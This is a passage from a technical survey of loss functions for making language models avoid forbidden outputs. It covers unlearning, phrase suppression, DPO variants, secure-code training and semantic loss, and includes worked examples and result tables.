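The best variants stay far closer to the original model than unlikelihood does, but most of that gain seems to come from how they treat the unmarked tokens. With likelihood on those tokens, replacing unlikelihood with the filtered target changed BLEU only from 37 to 34 or 39. BLEU rose to between 56 and 61 when the model also had to match the original's whole distribution on the unmarked tokens. The filtered target did remove the stray question marks by itself. The comparison omits unlikelihood combined with a KL penalty on the unmarked tokens, which Hosseini and colleagues used on BERT in 2021, so it doesn't show how much the filtered target helps when the rest of the model is equally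 well protected.

The results on summaries were less favourable. A program marked names and other entities that did not occur in the article. The original model had invented such entities in 21% of its summaries. Only one variant, with KL(model ‖ target) on marked tokens and likelihood on the rest, reached a 75% reduction. Its BLEU was slightly lower than unlikelihood's (49.2 against 50.3), and slightly more of its summaries still had invented entities (3.7% against 3.4%). Its text was cleaner than unlikelihood's, with 67 stray "??" against 324 and 99 repeated words against 127. For smaller reductions, the variants that match the whole distribution could stay much closer to the original model. Neither older penalty exceeded a BLEU of 54 at any weight.

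Zhang and colleagues repeated the summary experiment on a one-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2. For reductions in invented facts of up to about 50%, their losses again kept the outputs more similar to the original. Larger reductions were difficult to achieve with their losses. The older penalties did achieve them, with better BLEU scores, but introduced many more obvious disfluencies.

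Filtering the training data was a weak alternative. When the researchers fine-tuned T5 on the original dataset without the examples that contained invented entities, 13.6% of its summaries still contained them, and BLEU was 48. On the toxicity task, all the losses kept the model closer to the original when the marked text came from the model's own replies than when it came from labelled comments written by people.

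### When the original model is a poor guide

The filtered distribution keeps whatever else the original model would have written next, which is not always worth keeping. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same approach to unlearning, which means training a model to forget chosen material, in this case copyrighted files, insecure code and outdated library functions. Its method, PROD, deletes the unwanted token, rescales the rest and trains the model to match the result. Unlike the filtered distribution, PROD's target keeps only the most likely tokens, which together hold 80% of the probability.

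The untrimmed target did worst in their ablation, plausibly because they had first trained the models to memorise the copyrighted and insecure code. If the memorised token has probability 0.99, deleting it multiplies the probability of every other token by 100, so a stray symbol goes from 0.0005 to 0.05. If the token has probability 0.10, as in the running example, the multiplier is only 1.11. Trimming should therefore matter most where the model was nearly certain of the forbidden token.

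Jiang and colleagues found that earlier unlearning methods removed about 90% of the copyrighted code, but lost more than 60% of the model's performance on general programming problems. PROD had the best balance between forgetting and general performance on all three tasks. Jiang and colleagues also report that the target must be computed from the initial model. When they recomputed it from the model in training, the model tended to output only the most frequent token. This fits the drift in the table of pushes above, since a target that changes with the model can't pull it back to where it started.

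In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that suppressed probability may simply move to a close synonym. They direct it at negative likelihood, but it applies equally to the filtered distribution whenever the synonym was the model's second choice. Their method, PALU, takes the first three tokens of each sensitive passage and pulls the 5,000 highest logits there towards a common value, so that no single replacement is much more likely than the others. A KL penalty protects the ordinary tokens. On TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors, PALU gave Llama-2-7B a forgetting score of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the best rivals. The model's general utility was 0.624, down from 0.628 before unlearning.

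Whether flattening is better depends on the purpose of the rule. If the model must not reveal a fact, a synonym for the answer also breaks the rule, so the model should be uncertain. If the rule bans one word in otherwise good prose, giving the remaining candidates equal shares does needless damage. In the running example, the flattened distribution's KL divergence from the original is five times that of the filtered distribution. Zhai and colleagues report a small loss of fluency on Llama-2-7B, from 0.86 to 0.81, and none on the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

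### Final token preference optimization

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to remove phrases that language models overuse. The name "Elara", for example, was about 85,000 times as frequent in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text. Such tokens are hard to suppress without damaging the model because they are often its first choice, so training must change their logits a lot.

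The training data come from a decoding program called the Antislop sampler. It watches the text as the model generates it, and when a phrase from the banned list appears, it goes back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and draws again. A filter removes candidates that are too unlikely compared with the best one. At full strength the reduction is a factor of ten billion, which in practice amounts to a ban. At lower strengths the phrase survives if nothing else fits, as with "tapestry" in an essay about tapestry weaving. Each time the sampler goes back, it records an example with three parts:

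- the text so far, such as the opening of a story up to "Once upon a time, Princess";
- the rejected token that began the banned phrase, such as "Elara";
- a set of plausible alternatives at the same position, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

Final token preference optimization trains only on that last position. Its loss has three terms. The first compares the logit z_c of each alternative c with the logit z_r of the rejected token:

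gap_c = z_c − z_r

preference term = Σ_c w_c · log(1 + exp(m − gap_c)) / Σ_c w_c

The weight w_c is (m − gap_c)/m, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, where the margin m is 2 by default. An alternative has full weight while it is behind the rejected token, less weight as its lead grows, and none once it leads by m or more. When every alternative leads by at least m, this term stops training on that example.

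The second term is the average squared change since the start of training in the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives, ignoring changes within a small tolerance. The third is the same average for all other tokens, with no tolerance. The logits that need to change can therefore do so fairly freely, while the penalty keeps the others close to their starting values.

In the running example, let A be the rejected token and B and C the alternatives. B's logit already exceeds A's by 1.79 and C's by 0.92, so most of the weight is on C. If training only lowers A's logit, the preference term switches off after a drop of 1.08, with A's probability still at 3.6%. More generally, a lead of 2 makes each alternative at least 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token, so with four alternatives the rejected token's probability is guaranteed only to be below about 3.3%. Training often overshoots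 the margin, but the loss is still better suited to a phrase that should become rare than to one that must never appear.

Both penalties measure changes in logits, although KL divergence is the more usual way to keep a model near its reference. Paech and colleagues explain that a large change to a few logits alters every probability after the softmax, so a KL penalty would also push on tokens whose logits had not changed. In the example, lowering A's logit by 5 multiplies the probabilities of B, C and D by 1.11, although their logits are unchanged. A penalty on KL(original ‖ model) would then push B down by 0.066, C by 0.028 and D by 0.006, and push A back up by 0.099, whereas the squared-logit penalty on D is zero.

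This argument holds against a KL penalty towards the original distribution, but it is weak against targeted negative training, whose target already includes the rescaling. After the same drop in A's logit, KL(target ‖ model) pushes none of the four logits by more than 0.001. Penalizing squared logit changes also has a drawback, because the third term averages them over the vocabulary without weighting by probability. A change to a very common word's logit therefore counts only as much as the same change to the logit of a symbol the model almost never uses.

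The two methods also aim at different distributions. In one of Paech and colleagues' runs, the average logit change was −3.93 for rejected tokens, +1.23 for alternatives and −0.26 for all others. On average, this made the alternatives about 4.4 times more probable relative to those other tokens, whereas the filtered distribution would have kept their relative probabilities fixed. For character names, where the aim is more variety, this shift may be an advantage.

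### Suppressing a list of phrases in four ways

Paech and colleagues compared the new loss with three other methods on Gemma 3 12B, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. The other methods were the sampler itself, token banning, which blocks the first token of each pattern at every step, and direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known preference loss, trained on the same examples with one alternative token per rejected token. They generated 1,000 stories for each condition. GPT-5 scored the writing quality of these stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored separate stories of about 30,000 tokens. Lexical diversity combines several counts of distinct words and phrases, with the original model set to 100. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

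| Training (list size) | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| New loss (2,000) | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| New loss (4,000) | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| New loss (8,000) | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO (2,000) | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
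| DPO (4,000) | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO (8,000) | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

The sampler removed every listed pattern and scored slightly above the original model on writing quality. Token banning did far worse than any other method, with a quality score of 28 on the longest list, because many harmless words begin with a banned token. But the sampler has to go back and draw again, which cut the text generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. This slowdown is the main reason to train the suppression into the model.

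The gap between the new loss and DPO is large, but the settings exaggerate it. Training stopped when the alternatives beat the rejected token in 85% of examples. In a separate experiment, DPO's writing quality fell sharply once that share passed about 40%, so the main comparison trained DPO well past the point where it starts to harm the writing. The comparison also set DPO's β parameter to 0.1, and a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference. With β at 1.0, on a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO removed 74.7% of the patterns and lost less than 1% in quality, while the new loss removed 94.4% at similar quality.

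On Mistral Small 3.2, the new loss removed 89.5% of the patterns on a list of 1,000 and raised the quality score from 72.9 to 74.6. Llama 3.3 70B was more fragile and tended to repeat itself, so the researchers trained only its output layer, and suppression was lower, at 66.4%.

They also asked the models to use a banned phrase three times in a story. They think the ideal model complies, since a user who asks for an essay on tapestries needs the word. Under a hard constraint, each of those uses would be a violation. A developer can choose between these policies by changing the sampler's strength, while a trained model has one policy built into its weights.

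### Measuring what the model has kept

Zhang and colleagues measure retained quality as similarity to the original outputs, but their figures also allow a stricter test, which is to count the outputs that stayed exactly the same. Since 8.2% of the original replies were toxic, a perfect update with greedy decoding would change only those and leave the other 92% word for word the same. Their best variant left 40% the same. On the summaries, a perfect update would have left 79% unchanged, and the variant that reached the 75% cut left 7%. This test is harsh because, with greedy decoding, one small change in probability can alter a word and everything after it. Even so, most of the replies that changed were not toxic before the update.

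Similarity cannot show whether the changed outputs are worse, so the counts of repeated words and stray question marks are useful, but they cover only two kinds of fault. The model trained with unlikelihood produced 23 repeated words in its replies to comments, close to the original's 16, but also 1,122 stray "??".

Standard benchmarks can show almost none of the damage. After DPO on the longest list, GSM8K fell by 2.4 points and MMLU by 1.9, while the score for long stories fell by almost half and lexical diversity by a quarter. Mathematics problems need short answers in plain vocabulary, so a model can still solve them even when its fiction has become repetitive.

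The story scores come from other language models, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to replicate them. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that training made two families of 7-billion-parameter models more sensitive, as judges, to a story's length and to the order of presentation. GPT-5 is a much more capable judge and scored each story separately, so order could not have affected its scores, but length might have. The lexical counts involve no judge and rank the new loss and DPO in the same order as the story scores, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two methods.

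### The price of staying close

Both methods remove less when they hold the model closer to the original. Paech and colleagues show this by changing one setting at a time, again on Gemma 3 12B, where the original's writing quality was 67.8:

| Setting | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Change in rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty on rejected token and alternatives | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.50 |
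| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.93 |
| No penalty on rejected token and alternatives | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.31 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.02 |

With the larger margin, the preference term almost never switched off, and the model ended up repeating single words. The last increase, from 84.5% to 98.2%, therefore removed most of the writing quality. Targeted negative training has the same trade-off. The variant with KL(target ‖ model) on all tokens changed T5 least, but it could reduce the unwanted behaviour only to a certain level, whatever its weight. This is the central difficulty for a hard constraint, because the settings that preserve the model also leave a substantial share of the violations in place.

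Training with either method requires the original model's logits or probabilities for comparison. For targeted negative training, this means keeping a second model in memory and running an extra pass through it at every step. The finished model runs at normal speed. Both methods also require labels that identify the token at fault. For a list of phrases, string matching can produce these automatically. For toxicity, Zhang and colleagues argue that token labels need not cost much more than labels for whole texts, since a person has to find the offensive words anyway. They cite a 2023 study by Wu and others in which the two kinds of labelling took similar time. That argument doesn't apply to code that fails to compile when no single token is at fault. Unwanted words that nobody has flagged can also become more frequent as they replace flagged ones.

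Independent evidence on final token preference optimization is still limited. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites the method's 90% suppression rate but tests only methods that need no retraining. The most detailed follow-up is Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 report by Samuel Paech, the first author of *Antislop*. It applies the loss to small reasoning models that repeat a passage until they run out of space. The rejected token is the one that begins the first repeat, often "Wait" or "So", and up to 20 likely tokens serve as alternatives. A few of these rejected words start many of the loops, and suppressing them too strongly harms reasoning, so the pipeline limits how often each appears in the training data.

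The share of outputs with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Benchmark scores rose because the models now reached answers that the loops had prevented. These runs stopped when the alternatives were winning in only 35% of examples, much earlier than the 2025 runs. Liquid AI found that longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. Even a well-timed first round could expose other tokens that started loops elsewhere, so the company recommends further rounds to remove them.

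## Contrastive and preference losses on permitted and forbidden outputs

A negative sample alone often doesn't show which part of the output breaks the rule, so it helps to pair it with a permitted output that is otherwise nearly the same. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two Python functions that create an RSA key, one with 1,024 bits, which is too weak, and the other with 2,048 bits. Penalising the whole weak function would also lower the probability of its harmless import and return statements. Comparing the two functions shows that only the key size needs to be penalised.

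This works only if the two outputs match in other respects. If the permitted output in every pair is also longer or more polite, the loss rewards length or politeness too.

### From margins to direct preference optimization

Call the permitted output y+ and the forbidden one y−. Losses on pairs depend on the gap between their log-probabilities:

gap = log p(y+) − log p(y−)

A margin loss falls as this gap grows. The hinge form, max(0, m − gap), stops training on a pair once the gap reaches the margin m. The logistic form, log(1 + exp(m − gap)), continues training past that point, with a gradient that shrinks as the gap grows. Final token preference optimization uses the logistic form on the logits of single tokens.

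Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, compares each output's probability with its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before the update:

r(y) = log p(y) − log p_ref(y)

loss = −log σ( β · [ r(y+) − r(y−) ] )

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β is a strength parameter. Both values of r start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.693. The loss depends on how much the gap has grown, not on how large it is. If the forbidden output was originally a thousand times as likely as the permitted one, and β is 0.1, the two become equally likely only when the loss has fallen to 0.41. The loss can therefore fall while the forbidden output is still the more likely of the two.

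Each step raises log p(y+) and lowers log p(y−) with the same weight, which is β · σ(−β · growth of the gap). Suppose token C is preferred and token A rejected in the running example. The effects on the logits of B and D cancel, and the logits of C and A move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Tuan and Wang point out that unlikelihood training differs in this respect, because it also acts on the logits of all the other tokens. Once the logits of C and A have each moved by 1, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.027, 0.439, 0.497 and 0.037. The probability of C has nearly doubled from 0.25, whereas in the filtered distribution it would rise only to 0.278. This larger increase is useful if C is the correction the developer wants, but it distorts the model if C was only a convenient example of a permitted token.

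The parameter β determines how quickly the push fades. If the forbidden output has become a million times less likely while the permitted one has stayed the same, the push keeps 40% of its initial strength when β is 0.1, but about two millionths when β is 1. A small β therefore lets training suppress forbidden outputs much further and move the model further from its reference.

Under a hard constraint, a permitted output is always preferred to a forbidden one. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, describe a 2023 result by Azar and others that DPO overfits on such data, because the gap it aims for between the two outputs tends to infinity and the reference model no longer limits the update. Azar and others proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the gap a finite target. This protects the model but also limits how far training suppresses the forbidden output.

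### How the loss can fall while both outputs become less likely

Suppose that the reference model gives a permitted reply a log-probability of −40 and a forbidden one −42. With β at 0.1, three very different updates produce the same loss:

| | Permitted reply | Forbidden reply | Growth of the gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Permitted rises, forbidden falls | −38 | −50 | 10 | 0.313 |
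| Only forbidden falls | −40 | −52 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both fall | −52 | −64 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the permitted reply has become about 163,000 times less likely. Both replies have lost probability to outputs outside the pair, and the loss function does not depend on whether those outputs are permitted. Tuan and Wang add that DPO stops raising the preferred output's probability once the rejected output's probability is close to zero, so training may never restore the permitted reply's probability.

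In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured a case like the last row by training Pythia-410M, a small language model, on pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences. The average log-probability fell by 11.90 for preferred replies and by 26.35 for rejected ones, so the gap grew by 14.45. The log-probability of unrelated replies fell by 27.55. Researchers call the fall for preferred outputs likelihood displacement, and its size varies a lot between models. On the same data, the log-probability of LLaMA-7B's preferred replies fell by only 0.06.

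### Supporting the preferred output and limiting the penalty

Several variants from 2026 are designed to prevent this decline. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the weight of the rejected reply once its probability is low. It multiplies r(y−) by a gate, σ(50 · (s − 0.10)), where s is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. The gate is close to 1 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.10, and about 0.01 when s is 0.01.

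On Pythia-410M, the gate turned the fall of 11.90 in preferred replies into a rise of 1.17, and unrelated replies fell by only 1.42. Preferred replies rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tested. But Cal-DPO, an earlier variant that calibrates the r values towards a fixed target, raised preferred replies by 1.03 on Pythia-410M without a gate, and IPO limited their fall to 0.95. The evidence that the gate improves outputs is weak. Two GPT models acting as judges chose the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts.

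*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual replies over four passes through the data. Of the preferred replies that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO, the paper's own loss. As a preferred reply's probability falls, SquaredPO pulls it back towards the reference more strongly.

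SLIME has no reference model. Its loss adds three terms:

- a likelihood loss on the preferred reply;
- a penalty that grows as tokens of the rejected reply become unlikely, to stop their probabilities from collapsing;
- a margin loss on the gap per token, which becomes exactly zero when the gap reaches 1.5.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of three to four billion parameters and tested them on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of 10. Gemma 3 4B scored 4.71 after ordinary fine-tuning, 5.15 after DPO and 6.15 after SLIME. SLIME scored 5.21 without its likelihood term and 5.74 without its protection for rejected tokens. SLIME did not always beat DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, Llama 3.2 3B scored 11.1 with DPO and 9.7 with SLIME.

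These designs suit preferences between two acceptable replies better than hard constraints. A gap of 1.5 makes the rejected token only 4.5 times less likely than the preferred one. In the running example, with C at 0.25, SLIME's margin loss would stop pushing A down once its probability reached 0.056. Its protective term would then push A back up, since the penalty is 36 times as large at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.10. Gradient-Gated DPO has a milder version of this conflict. Its rejected replies fell by 7.31 instead of 26.35, which Mouiche and Bahi count as an improvement. For a forbidden output, the larger fall would be better if it did no other damage. None of the three papers reports how often its trained models produce forbidden outputs.

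### Security fixes as pairs

Secure code generation provides a test closer to a hard constraint. A program with a known type of security flaw is forbidden, and an analysis tool can check for many such flaws automatically. Programmers also produce suitable pairs of forbidden and permitted programs whenever they fix a flaw, because the old and new versions usually differ in only a few tokens.

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, collected 803 such pairs from GitHub, covering nine types of flaw. In one pair, the fix passes text through an escaping function before a web page displays it, so that attackers can't insert scripts. Their method, SVEN, leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead trains two prefixes, which are short sequences of vectors that the model processes before the prompt. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable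 code. A developer who wants secure code uses only the first.

SVEN applies different losses to different parts of each program. On the tokens that the fix changed, a likelihood loss trains each prefix to produce its own kind of code. A contrastive loss on the same tokens compares their probabilities under the two prefixes. For a token x of the secure version it is

−log( p_sec(x) / (p_sec(x) + p_vul(x)) )

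which equals −log σ(log p_sec(x) − log p_vul(x)). This is the logistic margin loss with m at zero, except that it compares one token under two prefixes instead of two outputs under one model. It also depends only on the gap, so He and Vechev keep the likelihood loss to raise p_sec(x) itself. On the unchanged tokens, a KL penalty holds the model with its prefix close to the original.

He and Vechev tested SVEN on CodeGen, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters, using programming tasks where the nine types of flaw are likely. Among programs that compiled, the secure share rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. They used HumanEval, a set of Python problems with automatic tests, to check that the model could still program. The share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, although the share solved within 100 attempts barely changed. A stronger contrastive loss reduced correctness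 further, while a stronger KL penalty limited the gain in security.

Security also improved on types of flaw that were missing from the training data, but by less. The share of secure outputs rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four such types and from 49.1% to 57.3% on thirteen others.

### Masked unlikelihood in SafeCoder

SafeCoder, the method of He and colleagues, adds security training to instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests. Training updates the model itself, so there is no second, insecure model to compare against in a contrastive loss. SafeCoder instead applies the likelihood loss to the secure program and the unlikelihood loss to the vulnerable one. A mask limits both losses to the tokens that differ between the two programs, which make up about 9% of a program on average. The same training run includes ordinary instruction examples, which preserve the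 model's other abilities.

Across six models, the secure share of programs was 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning and 89% to 93% with SafeCoder. First-attempt scores on HumanEval were 0.9 to 2.7 points lower. He and colleagues also removed parts of the method on two of the models:

| Training | Insecure programs, StarCoder-1B | HumanEval, StarCoder-1B | Insecure programs, Phi-2 | HumanEval, Phi-2 |
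|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 37.1% | 20.4% | 30.1% | 48.3% |
| SafeCoder | 7.9% | 19.4% | 9.1% | 46.1% |
| Without masks | 20.1% | 20.1% | 19.7% | 47.1% |
| Without unlikelihood | 13.0% | 19.3% | 21.0% | 46.7% |

Training on the same examples without masks more than doubled the share of insecure programs. The unlikelihood loss also clearly helped, whereas it slightly reduced accuracy in Mu and colleagues' mathematical experiments. A plausible reason for the difference is that the masks confine the loss to tokens that separate a bad program from a good one, while a wrong mathematical solution contains many harmless steps.

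SafeCoder's gains were mostly limited to the types of flaw in its training data. When He et al. tested four models on other types of flaw, the share of generated code that was secure rose by about ten percentage points for one model, fell by four for another and barely changed for the other two. They state that the method gives no formal guarantee.

### Preference losses on the changed tokens

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, applied preference losses to the same problem. They used GPT-4o to generate about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure programs, with explanations of each flaw. They started from SimPO, a margin loss that has no reference model and divides each output's log-probability by its length. Their version, localized preference optimization, applies this loss only to the tokens that differ between the two programs and adds a likelihood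 loss on the secure program's remaining tokens.

They trained StarCoder2-7B first with ordinary likelihood on the secure programs and then with each preference loss. On one security benchmark, the results were:

| Training | Programs with a security flaw | HumanEval, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Likelihood only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Then DPO on whole programs | 31.8% | 38.4% |
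| Then SimPO on whole programs | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Then localized preference optimization | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| The same without the added likelihood loss | 8.0% | 27.4% |

Training on whole programs with DPO or SimPO brought no improvement over ordinary likelihood training. Hasan and colleagues think that the many irrelevant tokens outweigh the few that matter. The structure of the loss supports this explanation. Before the first difference, the two programs in a DPO pair have identical contexts, so the upward and downward pushes on their shared tokens cancel. After it, the contexts differ, and the loss raises the probability of harmless tokens in one program while lowering the probability of the same tokens in the other.

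The last row of the table shows a risk of scoring security alone. Without the likelihood loss, the model had the fewest detected flaws but solved far fewer problems. Hasan and colleagues found that such training can lead a model to write incoherent code in which analysis tools detect no flaws.

### Retests on code that must also work

Later studies count a program as a success only if it is both secure and correct. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, retested the older methods on five more recent code models in this way. The table gives the share of programs that passed both tests:

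| Model | No added training | SVEN | SafeCoder | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% | 70.5% | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% | 61.0% | 52.2% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% | 68.1% | 58.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 80.7% |

SVEN made a clear difference on only two of the five models, and SafeCoder lowered the score on three. SafeCoder often made programs more secure, but fewer of them worked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeCoder, since He and colleagues designed it for use during instruction tuning and say it doesn't handle code completion, which these tests use.

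Huang and colleagues found that in four of the five models they tested, a simple classifier could detect vulnerable code more confidently from a middle or upper layer than from the last one. Their method, DeepGuard, therefore combines the top four layers and trains a small network to score each token's security. A hinge loss separates the average scores of the secure and vulnerable programs in each pair. A likelihood loss on the secure program and a KL penalty protect the model's other abilities.

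DeepGuard also adds a fixed bias to the logits during generation, raising tokens that were common in secure training programs and lowering those common in vulnerable ones. The bias is stronger when the security network gives the prompt a low score. When Huang and colleagues switched the bias off on Seed-Coder-8B, the share of secure and correct programs fell from 80.7% to 61.5%, about the same as for the untrained model. Almost all of the gain on that model therefore depended on the bias, probably because the hinge loss acts on the network's scores for finished programs, not on the probability that the model writes them.

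The bias lowers performance on ordinary tasks. Seed-Coder-8B solved 72.1% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt with the bias and 79.6% without it. CodeGuard+, a decoding method that needs no training, beat DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models, with 76.5% and 75.8% of its programs secure and correct.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on individual tokens but replaces fixed pairs with reinforcement learning. Its method, SRCode, first fine-tunes a model to detect and repair flaws. The model then writes its own programs, and a separate teacher model marks the tokens that implement a defence, such as a bounds check. SRCode gives each marked token a fixed bonus. If the program contains a flaw, SRCode divides a penalty equally among all the program's tokens, so only the bonuses target particular tokens.

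On a benchmark of C and C++ tasks that tests both security and correctness, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had these success rates:

| Training | Secure and correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| SafeCoder | 19.2% |
| Training on Hasan and colleagues' data | 23.1% |
| SRCode's fine-tuning only | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, no token bonuses | 30.8% |
| Full SRCode | 38.5% |

Reinforcement learning without the token bonuses did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone, so the bonuses account for the gain at that stage. SafeCoder's results again show why the joint measure matters, since on a separate benchmark that scores only security, it raised the same model from 75.9% to 87.2%, close to SRCode's 88.7%. The token bonuses also make training depend on the teacher's accuracy, because if the teacher marks a faulty check as a defence, training rewards the model for writing the flaw.

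## Losses computed from the constraint itself

The losses described so far all need examples of violations, such as repeated phrases or insecure programs. If developers can write the rule as a logical formula, they can instead raise the total probability of every output that satisfies it, without collecting any violations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed adding this term to the ordinary loss for a formula α:

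semantic loss = −log P(α), where P(α) = Σ P(x) over all outputs x that satisfy α

### Exactly one of three bits

Suppose a network outputs three bits, which are on with independent probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The rule is that exactly one must be on, which permits three of the eight possible outputs:

| Permitted output | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| 0 1 0 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
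| 0 0 1 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 |

The permitted outputs have a total probability of 0.572, so the violation rate is 42.8% and the semantic loss is −log 0.572, or 0.559. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to each bit's logit is the bit's probability of being 1 given that the rule holds, minus its current probability of being 1. For the first bit this is 0.504/0.572 − 0.8, or +0.081. For the other two it is −0.206 and −0.076. Training therefore moves the network towards 1 0 0, which was already the most likely permitted output.

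In the four-token example, the formula "the next token is not A" has probability 1 − p(A), so its semantic loss equals the unlikelihood loss. The semantic loss also shares two of unlikelihood's weaknesses. It doesn't control how the model divides probability among permitted outputs, and its gradient shrinks as violations become rare. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) expresses DPO and related losses in a generalised version of the semantic loss framework.

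A formula can also be satisfied in an unhelpful way. Take the rule "if the program opens a file, it closes it", and suppose that opening and closing are independent, each with probability 0.5. The pushes are +0.167 on closing and −0.167 on opening, so training discourages opening files as strongly as it encourages closing them. The rule also holds in three of the four combinations, so it is easy to satisfy by chance. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses such formulas to evaluate language models and corrects for this by measuring how far a model exceeds the chance level.

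Xu and colleagues tested the loss on small networks. One network had to mark the edges of a shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid. Without the loss, it got 86% of individual edges right, but only 7% of its outputs were valid paths. With the loss, 70% were valid, and the share of completely correct answers rose from 5.6% to 28.5%. Another network had to rank four types of sushi by a person's preferences, and the loss raised its share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%. Even with the loss, 30% of the paths and about 45% of the rankings were still invalid.

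### When the sum is tractable

Listing the permitted outputs works for three bits, but some formulas permit billions. A program can avoid the list by reading the bits in order and updating two probabilities, that no bit has been on so far and that exactly one has. After the first bit, these are 0.2 and 0.8. After the second, they are 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. After the third, the probability of exactly one is 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.572, as before.

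Compiling a formula into a circuit achieves the same saving more generally. The circuit consists of AND and OR gates, where the inputs of an AND gate never share a variable and at most one input of an OR gate can be true at a time. Replacing AND with multiplication and OR with addition then gives P(α) in a single pass, in time proportional to the size of the circuit. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) notes that the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula in the worst case, but that practical rules usually have enough repeated structure to keep its size manageable.

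This shortcut requires the bits to be independent. The total of 0.62 combines the beginnings 1 0 and 0 1, and multiplying it by 0.9 is correct only if the third bit has the same probability after both. In an autoregressive model, which generates each token given all the earlier ones, that probability can differ after every beginning, so the program can't merge them. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text ends in "love". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token text has about 10⁸⁹ possible beginnings before its last token. Computing this probability is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, even though the rule concerns only one token.

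Sampling can estimate P(α), but it may miss rare violations.

### The pseudo-semantic loss

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, compute the formula's probability under a simpler distribution centred on a sample:

1. The model generates an output y.
2. For each position in y, a program substitutes every possible token while keeping the rest of y fixed, and the model computes the probability of each resulting sequence.
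3. Dividing these probabilities by their total for that position gives the probability of each token there, given the rest of y.
4. The program treats the positions as independent, with these probabilities, and passes them through the compiled circuit.
5. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the result.

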